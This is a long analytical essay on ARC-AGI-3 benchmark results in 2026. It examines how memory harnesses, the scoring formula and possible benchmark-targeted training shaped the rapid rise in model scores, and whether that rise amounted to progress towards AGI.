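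| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing both the memory and the model raises the score by 92 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. Changing the memory first adds about 22 points, and changing the model then adds 70. In the other order, the model adds 55 points and the memory 37. The memory change therefore accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of the apparent jump, and the model for the rest. The share depends on the order because better memory helped the stronger model more. With the memory setup held constant, the newer model raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or from about 30% to 99.9%, and both are very large improvements.

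### Is memory a form of human help?

Chollet's main reply to the critics in March, as Harvey paraphrased it, was that models perform well only when people build an elaborate scaffolding, or harness, around them. This scaffolding is the human intelligence, and the model merely carries it out. By this argument, a true AGI would need no human in the loop. The technical paper likewise argues that the test should not measure how much human intelligence went into designing a system for it.

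One way to test the argument is to look at what the scaffolding adds. The foundation's own program that replays human moves adds everything, because people found every solution. An instruction telling the model that a shrinking row of dots usually means remaining moves adds less, but it still gives away something the player was supposed to discover. Chollet is right that in both cases a high score is better evidence of the designers' ability than of the model's.

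Retained reasoning adds nothing of this sort, because the model wrote every word it preserves. Compaction shortens the history of the game without adding any facts, and OpenAI developed it for long conversations and programming jobs. These features do reflect the intelligence of the engineers who thought of them, but so does every other part of the model, and discarding its reasoning after each move was just as much a human decision. Human testers could remember their plans between moves, and nobody considered their memories outside help.

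The foundation's rules were also hard to defend on this point because they depended on where a feature ran. In its technical paper, the foundation allowed companies to use any tools behind their own interfaces, where it could not see them. If OpenAI had made compaction permanent instead of a setting for customers to switch on, the foundation would have accepted it from the start. The foundation also predicted in the paper that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside models, as step-by-step reasoning already had. So Chollet's concession in July followed naturally from what the foundation had written in April.

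Some systems, such as AVO, are harder to classify. AVO's memory is general, and Nvidia developed it for different work. But its supervisor applies a human idea about what to do when stuck, and Nvidia borrowed parts of AVO's connection to the games from VISTA, whose designers had studied the games. The competition entries are easier to classify because their developers made them for this test. Even if their note-taking is general, they don't meet Chollet's standard.

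The foundation has kept the Standard harness because it treats all companies alike, which is useful for comparing models, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reasonable demand on an AGI. A clever person who knew they would forget everything once a minute would soon start writing things down, and Astra and Fable 5.2 evidently do this well. But the Standard harness therefore measures both learning a game and taking good notes about it. A low score might reflect a lack of either skill, whereas Chollet's argument from the gap was about learning. The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses.

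### How much of the spring gap came from the setup

No one has published a result for a spring model with proper memory on the semi-private games, so any answer is an estimate.

The scoring formula was a minor factor in the low scores, since even with full credit for every completed level, the best launch score would have been at most 12.5%.

The best available guide to the effect of memory is OpenAI's experiment, in which the two settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games at the beginning of June. If better memory had multiplied its score by the same factor, it would have scored about 14%. The average person scored about 48% on those games, so the setup would account for roughly a fifth of the gap between Opus 4.8 and the average person. The same factor would raise Opus 4.6's score on the semi-private games from 0.50% to only 1.4%.

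This calculation is crude because the factor may differ between models. It could be much larger for GPT-5.4, which had not been passing itself any notes. The tr87 result also shows that a purpose-built harness could raise a spring model's score on a single game from zero to almost full marks. But better memory may help little if a model rarely has a correct idea to remember.

The later Standard scores support the estimate. Claude models went from 0.50% in March to 30.2% in July and 81.2% in the autumn, while the Standard harness remained minimal. Since a later model could score 81% under these conditions, the conditions alone do not explain why an earlier one scored below 1%. Most of the spring gap, perhaps four-fifths of it, was therefore due to the models, including their poor note-taking.

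By July the setup had come to account for about 70% of the gap between Sol and the average person on the public games. Sol was 35 points behind with the foundation's software and 10 points behind with the two settings on. The critics' explanation was largely wrong for the models they first wrote about, but it became largely right when newer models came out a few months later.

Running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the semi-private games with their makers' memory features switched on would test this view directly. In June, ARC Prize decided not to retest the six earlier models even with the corrected instructions, because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000.

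## Whether the rapid rise in scores was real progress toward AGI

The models of late 2026 could learn, in few moves, hidden games that earlier models could not, so part of the rise was progress in Chollet's sense. It is less clear how far the improvement extended beyond small turn-based games. Nobody has shown that an AI company trained a model on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, but the companies had reasons to do so, and one of the new models improved much less on an independent set of puzzle games.

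### The scores from March to December

These are scores on the 55 semi-private games with the Standard harness:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
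| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The scores up to September come from ARC Prize's own pages, such as its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and its page on Opus 5. The last three come from Faisal's report on ARC Prize's December results. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists only the better of each model's two harness scores on ARC-AGI-3, so it shows 97.72% for Fable 5.2. TNW noticed that Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%.

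The foundation changed the scoring in April and the instructions in June, and it tested Opus 5 only at "High" effort, which may have understated what that model could do. These differences in method don't come close to explaining the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

Many models still scored low while the top scores rose. xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 10.05% in September and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 5.81% in October, whichever harness those scores came from. The high scores came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three had a model above 97% within ten weeks of one another, with the companies' own memory features switched on.

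### Why the jump looks so sudden

In the table, the ability seems to appear suddenly in July, partly because a good score requires many successes in a row. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, and the late levels count for most of the score.

A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose a game has six levels, and a player completes each level it reaches with the same probability *p*, using exactly the baseline number of actions. The expected score is then

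(*p* + 2*p*² + 3*p*³ + 4*p*⁴ + 5*p*⁵ + 6*p*⁶) / 21

| Chance of completing each level | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 24.8% |
| 90% | 64.2% |

The chance of completing a level goes up by 20 points each time, but the score goes up by 2 points, then 6, 16 and 39. An AI that improved at a steady rate would therefore seem to barely improve at first and then improve rapidly.

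The real scores imply that the chance of completing each level was about 9% for the best launch model, 20% for Opus 4.8, 48% for Sol, 74% for Opus 5 and 90% for Astra. These estimates are rough. The first level of a real game is much easier than the last, and the early models also lost points by wasting moves, so they probably completed more levels than these estimates suggest, which would make the true rise even more gradual.

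Scores rose quickly, from 20% in June to 90% in September, but that is different from models gaining an ability they did not have in spring. Chollet, in Semafor's paraphrase, had treated any rapid rise in scores as real progress. On this test, though, a rapid rise was likely at some point even if the models only improved steadily.

### How Astra played

With the Standard harness, a model keeps only what it writes down, so its notes are a good record of what it had understood. In the public game s5i5, Astra wrote:

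`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

The 9 and the 14 are colours, and the pairs in brackets are positions on the grid. ARC Prize explains that the line matches operations to the controls that perform them. Clicking the cell at (39,4) presumably shortens the part with colour 9, and clicking (59,11) lengthens the part with colour 14. A little earlier in the same game, Astra had written a plan:

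`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

Astra's plan was to lengthen part 8 to three units, pull part 10 back to two, then shorten part 8 to one. Lengthening a part and then shortening it two steps later makes sense if one can predict what the arrangement in between will achieve. The models from the spring had typically noticed what a single key did and then formed a wrong theory of the game. Astra's notes contain the local effects and a plan that depends on how they interact.

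Other notes recorded the turn number, the player's position and whether the player was carrying anything. The foundation had seen models keep such notes before, but it thought Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

The examples come from public games, so they do not prove that Astra worked out these rules for itself. Its score on the hidden semi-private games is better evidence.

Astra was also not the first model to play this way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and written its own equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do before. Both models were strong at mathematics and may have applied mathematical methods to the games. If so, the rise in scores came at least partly from a general skill, since algebra is useful for more than puzzles.

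The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In tu93, the maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added one for the rules of combat, one for the moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

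Earlier in the summer, people had designed a harness around much the same method. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against the game, and use it to plan. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98% on the public games. That figure is slightly generous, because the researchers used the stronger model, Fable 5, to rerun every game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and kept the better result.

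By September, Astra was building programs of this kind in a harness that, as far as the foundation's account shows, supplied only the means to run them and search past moves. The foundation had expected models to absorb ideas from harnesses in this way. Astra may have been better at deciding for itself how to approach an unfamiliar problem, or OpenAI may have trained it on records of systems that already worked this way. Only the first is the kind of progress Chollet had in mind, and the published results do not distinguish between the two.

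### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A saving of that size would mean finishing a level with a 40-action baseline in about 19 actions. Before the launch, the foundation had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. It thought that even an AI that won a game would probably have explored far more than a person.

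Hardly any of this advantage appears in the score, because credit for a level stops growing once a player is about 7% below the baseline.

Astra's result shows that it did not rely on brute force, which Chollet had said should not count. StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview contest, did rely on it, and its performance collapsed once the organisers began to score action efficiency. Scarfe and the program's developer, Dries Smit, discuss why in a podcast episode recorded with Tufa Labs.

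The claim that Astra learns more efficiently than people is harder to support. The human testers had no financial reason to save moves, so many of them probably pressed keys freely to see what would happen. Astra could think with no time limit before every move. Nobody has measured how few actions people would take if they had a good reason to be careful.

Astra also used a lot of computing to keep its number of moves low. Its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and most of that was for their time. It estimated that the energy a human brain uses in one attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

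Efficient play does not rule out preparation either, since a model trained on games that imitate the benchmark's would presumably need fewer moves to understand a new one.

### Did the companies prepare for the test?

Any developer could study the public games and make more of the same type, and the publicity that ARC scores bring gave developers a motive.

The Decoder describes how Anthropic might have done it. People could label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, could then reward exploring, working out rules and correcting mistakes. The Decoder also says that, unlike Anthropic's earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. This point is weaker than it sounds, because the foundation had already released three games in the same format in the summer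 of 2025.

Anthropic has not explained its gain, and no direct evidence has emerged that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trained a model on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3.

The best indirect evidence comes from Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had also improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Two of the games were especially telling:

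- In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it had made a single move.
- In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

Opus 5 knew the rules before its first move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than discovered the rules by playing. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from the genre, but no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used. The puzzle's mechanics are so common that ordinary text about video games might have been enough for Opus 5 to recognise it.

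Kamradt replied that a conventional puzzle may be a weak test of novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game may be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it trailed far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller.

The difference in size is weaker evidence than it looks because of how ARC-AGI-3 converts success on levels into a score. In the simplified model above, the score rises from 1.5% to 30.2% when the chance of completing a level rises from 20% to 74%, so an almost fourfold increase in that chance produces a twentyfold increase in the score. On a benchmark that gave equal credit for every level, the same improvement would produce a much smaller relative increase, even if the improvement were completely general. Without knowing how Witness awards points, one cannot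 tell how much of the difference is due to scoring.

Some preparation still seems likely, because it was easy to do and the test received so much attention. It would have to have taught the models something about how to approach an unfamiliar game, since the semi-private set mostly has different mechanics from the public one and memorising games would not have worked. It is unclear how widely that lesson applies. Ning compared this with programming, where models first mastered HumanEval, an early set of short exercises, then did well in regularly updated competitions, and eventually became useful coding agents. On that view, training for a benchmark can be an early stage of a broader improvement.

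### The same models on other tests

If Astra had become a better learner in general, it should also have improved on tests that have nothing to do with coloured grids. Astra was almost exactly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's composite index, but it improved on the one from the research group Epoch AI. An index depends on which benchmarks its makers choose and how they weight them, so a model can easily improve on one and not on another.

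Individual tests are more informative. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when one test starts at 8% and another at 83%, so the last column below gives the share of the gap to 100% that Astra closed. The scores on the other tests come from OpenAI's launch material.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
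| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 60% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 28% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (ordinary computer software) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% | 12% |

By this measure, ARC-AGI-3 is not an outlier, since Astra covered more of the distance in mathematics. If the company had tuned its model for this one set of games, ARC-AGI-3 would probably stand out. But the two tests at the top have exact rules and definite solutions, while the three at the bottom are closer to office work, with ordinary software and messier tasks. The foundation stresses that its games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Astra seems to have improved most on closed problems like these.

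Small differences in OpenAI's figures deserve little weight. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five numbers had changed after publication. Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The listed FrontierMath score for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%.

Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest Standard score, is also good at many other things. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable and its twin model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. We would expect results like these if high scores on the games went with general ability. But they are only weak evidence of that, because a newer model is usually better than its predecessor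 at most things, whether or not it has become better at learning new games.

### What offline systems can do

The foundation released the results of ARC Prize 2026 on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. In the parallel ARC-AGI-2 competition, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Three other teams passed the 85% target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) had set.

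Far more people entered than in the previous contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that contest, reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The two competitions in 2026 drew a total of 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. Entrants could also build on much better open models than the year before.

All these systems run offline and on a tight budget. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a limit of $50 of computing for 120 grid puzzles, or about 42 cents each, and describes the entries as "purpose-built".

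A system can do surprisingly well on grid puzzles while being able to do almost nothing else. The 2025 winners, two researchers at Nvidia, adapted a language model with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and beat far larger models at the time. In 2026, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses no neural network and instead searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Combined with the Nvidia solution, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

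Narrow programs have done much worse on ARC-AGI-3. After StochasticGoose stopped working, Smit's team at Tufa Labs changed its approach. ARC Prize describes the team's winning entry at the midpoint of the 2026 contest as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Frieder's system also relied on an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it used for both competitions. It scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody trained it on the test games, and it had no special method for exploring beyond what the model wrote in its own files, though it switched to a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning after six of its nine hours.

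So ARC-AGI-3 seems to be a better test of generality than ARC-AGI-2 was. The successful offline systems needed a model that could already write programs and reason about unfamiliar rules. Even so, a small team without a frontier model could score above 70% on games the system had never seen, using one graphics card and a compressed open model. Much of the credit for such scores belongs to the people who decided how the system should take notes, test ideas and divide its time.

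So the same score can mean different things for different systems. Astra was not built specifically for these games, and in the Standard harness it got little more than an instruction to win and a chance to keep notes. Its 62.7% is therefore better evidence of general ability than a contest entry's 72.56%, unless OpenAI put equivalent engineering for these games into Astra's training.

### What followed the jump on ARC-AGI-1

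Scores on the first two ARC tests also rose quickly, and enough time has passed to see what came next.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored about 5%. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" in what AI could do, and said o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before.

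OpenAI had also prepared, and told the foundation that it had trained the tested version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. There is no such direct evidence for ARC-AGI-3. The preparation undoubtedly helped, but the system was also a real advance. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs", or large language models. Companies soon used reasoning systems for programming, and in 2026 successor systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

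This is the best evidence that a rapid rise in scores on an ARC test means progress. It also shows that a company can make a genuine advance while training for a test. So even if OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on similar games, that would not settle whether the 2026 rise was real progress.

The advance had limits that the score did not show. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later with the same kind of grids but harder rules, and the reasoning models scored in the low single digits.

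### What followed the rise on ARC-AGI-2

The rise on ARC-AGI-2 took longer and depended more on engineering. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% and a system from the start-up Poetiq 54%. Poetiq's system used what the foundation calls a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, checks it against the worked examples, and uses the errors to improve its next attempt. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the same system then scored 75% with GPT-5.2, above the 60% average of human testers. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC and might not work on real problems.

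People could solve every puzzle, despite the 60% average. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post about the result, quotes the foundation's rule that at least two people had to solve each puzzle within two attempts. The rule for the later games was much the same.

By the summer of 2026, frontier models no longer needed Poetiq's help. Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June and Sol 92.5% in July.

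If this had been progress in learning unfamiliar things generally, ARC-AGI-3 should have been much easier for the same models. It was not. When the games came out in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both older tests as effectively saturated, largely because of scaffolding, and every frontier model scored below 1% on the new one. Sol's 92.5% on the grids went with 7.8% on the games, or about 30% by OpenAI's estimate once the model could remember its own reasoning. Other developers' models have shown the same split since:

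| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (better harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Models did become more broadly capable during those months, and Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. But the gains were mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt much as the refinement loop checked each grid. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores was a good guide to progress on problems with checkable answers, but not to how well models would play a game without instructions.

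Chollet's claim about rapid gains therefore held up well for ARC-AGI-1 but only partly for ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, observers have had three months to look for wider effects. According to Faisal, the foundation has pointed to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and believes both used the abilities that the games require: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. It is easy to accept that the proofs required planning and memory, but mathematicians had already set the goal in both cases.

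Better evidence would come from work where nobody has stated the rules or what counts as success. The professional tasks in AutomationBench are a partial substitute, since they at least resemble what people do at work. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on them, which is a large gain for one generation of models. But if such work mostly required learning new games, we would expect a much larger gain, given how much scores on the games rose.

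## Whether passing the test meant that AGI had arrived

Astra's near-perfect score removed the foundation's argument that AGI had not arrived, which depended on a gap between people and machines at the games. The score was not enough to show that AGI had arrived, and people at the foundation had said beforehand that it would not be. Critics who accused the foundation of moving the goalposts were mostly wrong about the history, but they had better grounds to complain about its publicity and possibly about its next test.

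### What the test's makers said

ARC Prize published its verdict on Astra on 3 September, the day Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". It called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models could do and wrote that Astra had cleared the bar set by ARC-AGI-3, which was to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and reach a goal in it without instructions. But ARC Prize was "not claiming that it is AGI", and TNW quoted Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

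These statements are weaker than the ones from the spring. In April the foundation wrote, "We do not yet have AGI," but in September it and Knoop spoke only about what they could claim and what evidence they had. The weaker wording was justified, because once a model could learn the games as efficiently as people, the games no longer gave any reason to say that AGI was absent. Anyone who still wanted to say so needed to name another skill that people can learn and Astra cannot. Swimming would qualify under a literal reading of the foundation's definition, which covers "any skill a human can" acquire. The foundation did not use this argument, which would rule out every system without a body.

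Other observers drew different conclusions from the same score. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines the first stage of AGI as a system that works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over several days. That is a low bar, because a system that works in only one domain is not obviously general, and the coding agents of early 2026 may well have met most of the definition.

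In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, chose the label "Proto-AGI". He saw no evidence yet of open-ended invention or of superiority at most economically valuable work. He read Brockman's remark as a historical claim, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of the functions of today's phones. The comparison holds only if later models reach AGI by building on what Astra did, which nobody could know in September.

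### Chollet's revised forecast

Chollet reacted mainly to the speed of progress, in a post that a commenter quotes at length in the discussion that intenex started. He recalled that people had asked him at the launch when a frontier model would saturate the test, and that he had guessed about a year, depending on how hard the companies aimed at it. It took less than six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He expected the new models to challenge opinions that people had formed by using older ones. He had reacted similarly to OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces.

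He also moved his AGI forecast earlier. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report in The Decoder, gives neither the old date nor the new one. According to the machine-written summary of his Y Combinator interview, he expected AGI by about 2030. If that was still his view in the summer, the new date is before 2030.

The factor of two describes how long one benchmark lasted, and it does not necessarily apply to AGI. Halving the time between September 2026 and the start of 2030 would put AGI in about May 2028. That date assumes that progress on everything still missing, including abilities the games do not test, will be as fast as progress on the games.

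Chollet's original estimate also came with a condition. In February, before the launch, he had written that scores would go up fast "if big labs start directly targeting the benchmark like they did for ARC-2". The six-month result could therefore reflect faster progress towards AGI or heavier preparation for the test, and only faster progress is a reason to expect AGI sooner. Chollet evidently leaned towards faster progress. Astra's gains in mathematics and on professional tasks give him some support, but the quoted post does not explain how he ruled out preparation.

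The February remark was also about models with "a minimal harness". By that measure, nobody had saturated the test by early December, when the best score in the Standard harness was 81.2%. Chollet's guess of a year may still be about right for a minimal harness. Progress was twice as fast as he guessed only if the result with OpenAI's memory features counts.

Another commenter asked whether six months instead of twelve was much of a surprise. A single rough guess can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but other people close to the test also underestimated progress, which is better evidence than Chollet's mistake alone that progress outran informed expectations. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk that the winning system probably would not use transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and that no big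 lab would solve the test "by throwing money and compute at the problem". OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra works, so Donkers could still be right about the design. But competition entries that used open language models also scored above 70% on hidden games, so most of the score evidently did not require a new paradigm.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI mainly because the games contain so little of the world. It described their scope and format as "tightly bounded", with fixed rules and closed goals.

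Suppose a company asks an employee to find out why customers are cancelling their subscriptions. This task is less predictable than the maze game ls20, where a player who sees an object change the symbol once can rely on it to do the same thing next time. Customers give different answers, some of them untrue, and their reasons may change over time. The employee needs many observations and may still be wrong. The employee also gets less feedback. A player with a mistaken idea of the goal in ls20 can discover the mistake because the game shows when each level is completed. The employee has no such signal that the problem is solved, or that the company should have been asking about something other than prices.

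A player could be excellent at the games and poor at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, found some signs of this. According to TNW, Astra scored around 80 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on long knowledge-work projects, but about 80 points lower on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks, which Pixel Magazine identifies as GDPval-AA v2. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale an 80-point deficit means that the older model's work would win about 61% of the time. Astra also did worse than Sol at banking support and at reasoning over long texts.

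These regressions are hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra is ready to replace most office workers. They are weaker evidence about whether it learns efficiently, because most tasks on such benchmarks require skills that a model should already have. A model could get much better at learning new things without getting better at spreadsheets.

### Marcus on symbolic world models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, published his reaction the same day and labelled it very tentative. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model "pretty impressive" and its success on the games "great", but said it was not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task".

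Marcus was most pleased by how Astra had played. For nearly a decade he had argued that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate like algebra. Many researchers had been hostile to the idea. Astra's algebra-like notes are close to what he had in mind, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product worked this way.

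The notes support the claim that explicit models help, but they are weaker support for the view that developers have to add symbolic machinery to a neural network to get them. If Astra is an ordinary language model that learned in training to write compact notes, then his opponents were right that such networks can pick up symbolic methods by themselves. Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works, and without that information nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra is such a model.

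For Marcus, the key question was how robust the ability is. The games don't test this, because a model never does worse for treating a rule as certain. A harder test would change a rule halfway through, or make a control fail one time in ten, and then check whether the model revised its notes. Marcus expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also wanted to see it attempt the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them, although one is mastering a new video game and Astra had just learned 55 small ones.

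### The charge of moving the goalposts

The foundation put AGI in the name of its test and told the public that we did not have AGI as long as the gap between AI and people remained. It called its human data the "receipt", and its president described the claim as falsifiable. Semafor reported that the test would warn when true AGI arrived. For months, people who doubted the AI companies could point to scores below 1%. Then a model finished every one of the semi-private games, mostly in fewer moves than people, and the foundation replied that this was not AGI and that it was thinking about further tests. This was the third ARC test that models had saturated, and computers had mastered chess decades earlier and Go after that. If the foundation treats low scores as evidence against AGI but does not treat high scores as evidence for it, then no result could have changed its mind, and its claim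 that "we do not have AGI" was never falsifiable.

intenex made the positive version of this argument, calling Astra "effectively AGI" because it had passed the best-known benchmark for measuring progress towards AGI after several rounds of making it harder. Others had seen the dispute coming. In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a poster predicted in March that Chollet would respond to a solved test by saying the companies had gamed it, and would then release ARC-AGI-4. In a bad case, the poster thought, this could go on for 25 years.

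The charge is mostly wrong about what the foundation and its followers had said beforehand. In spring 2025, a commentator in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* wrote that failing that test showed a system was not AGI, but that solving it would not prove a system was AGI. Donkers said the same about ARC-AGI-3 a year later, and Chollet told Fast Company in March that solving the games would not make a system human-level. In July, when the best models were still far from a perfect score, a reader of the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge compared the test to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which experiments can refute a theory but never prove it.

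The best evidence that Chollet did not equate saturating the test with AGI is his February forecast, in which he expected models to saturate it in about a year. If he had equated the two, he would have been predicting AGI for early 2027, but the date attributed to him was about 2030. Only half of the forum poster's prediction came true. The foundation started on ARC-AGI-4, but Chollet treated Astra's result as faster progress than he had expected and did not dismiss it as gaming.

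The critics are right that if a low score makes AGI less likely, a high score must make it more likely, at least a little. The reader who cited Popper went too far in saying that even 100% would "still be irrelevant". But the two effects need not be the same size. In the invented example earlier, a low score cut the probability of AGI from 10% to 0.8%, and a high score raised it to 26%. Someone with those beliefs should take Astra's result seriously and still think Astra is probably not an AGI. The foundation's phrase "meaningful progress towards generalization" is compatible with this view.

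The complaint about publicity is harder to answer. The careful statements were in interviews and a technical paper, while the name, the "receipt" and the launch figures reached far more people. The preview page added to the problem with its phrase about declaring "the arrival of AGI" once a machine learned as efficiently as people. A reader who had seen only that material could reasonably have expected a different announcement in September.

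The foundation can also say that no model has fully passed under its preferred conditions. ARC Prize wrote in September that "a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3" in the Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes. Kamradt had already said in the spring that an AGI would not need a harness at all, so the requirement was not invented after the result. On this view, Astra's 62.7% and the 81.2% that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November were both fails.

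This is a weak reason not to call a model AGI. OpenAI estimates that the average person scored about 48% on the easier public games, with a normal memory. Nobody has measured how people would do if they forgot their reasoning after every move, but they would hardly do better. Models may also meet the requirement soon, because the best Standard score rose by more than 18 points between September and November. When a model does score 100% in the Standard harness, the foundation will presumably say that this is not proof of AGI, which would be consistent with everything above.

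### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

In September the foundation was considering how to test two things that the games leave out. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The other was open-ended innovation, in which nobody has set a goal in advance.

Faisal reports that the foundation is developing its next test, ARC-AGI-4, for release in the first quarter of 2027. It is aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas and not only applying known ones. Case and Danger likewise say that its subject is open-ended innovation. The foundation chose this aim because of the year's mathematics, which it thought had shown that AI could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. A small example is FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra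 solved two of them, at up to $300 per attempt, and no other model solved any.

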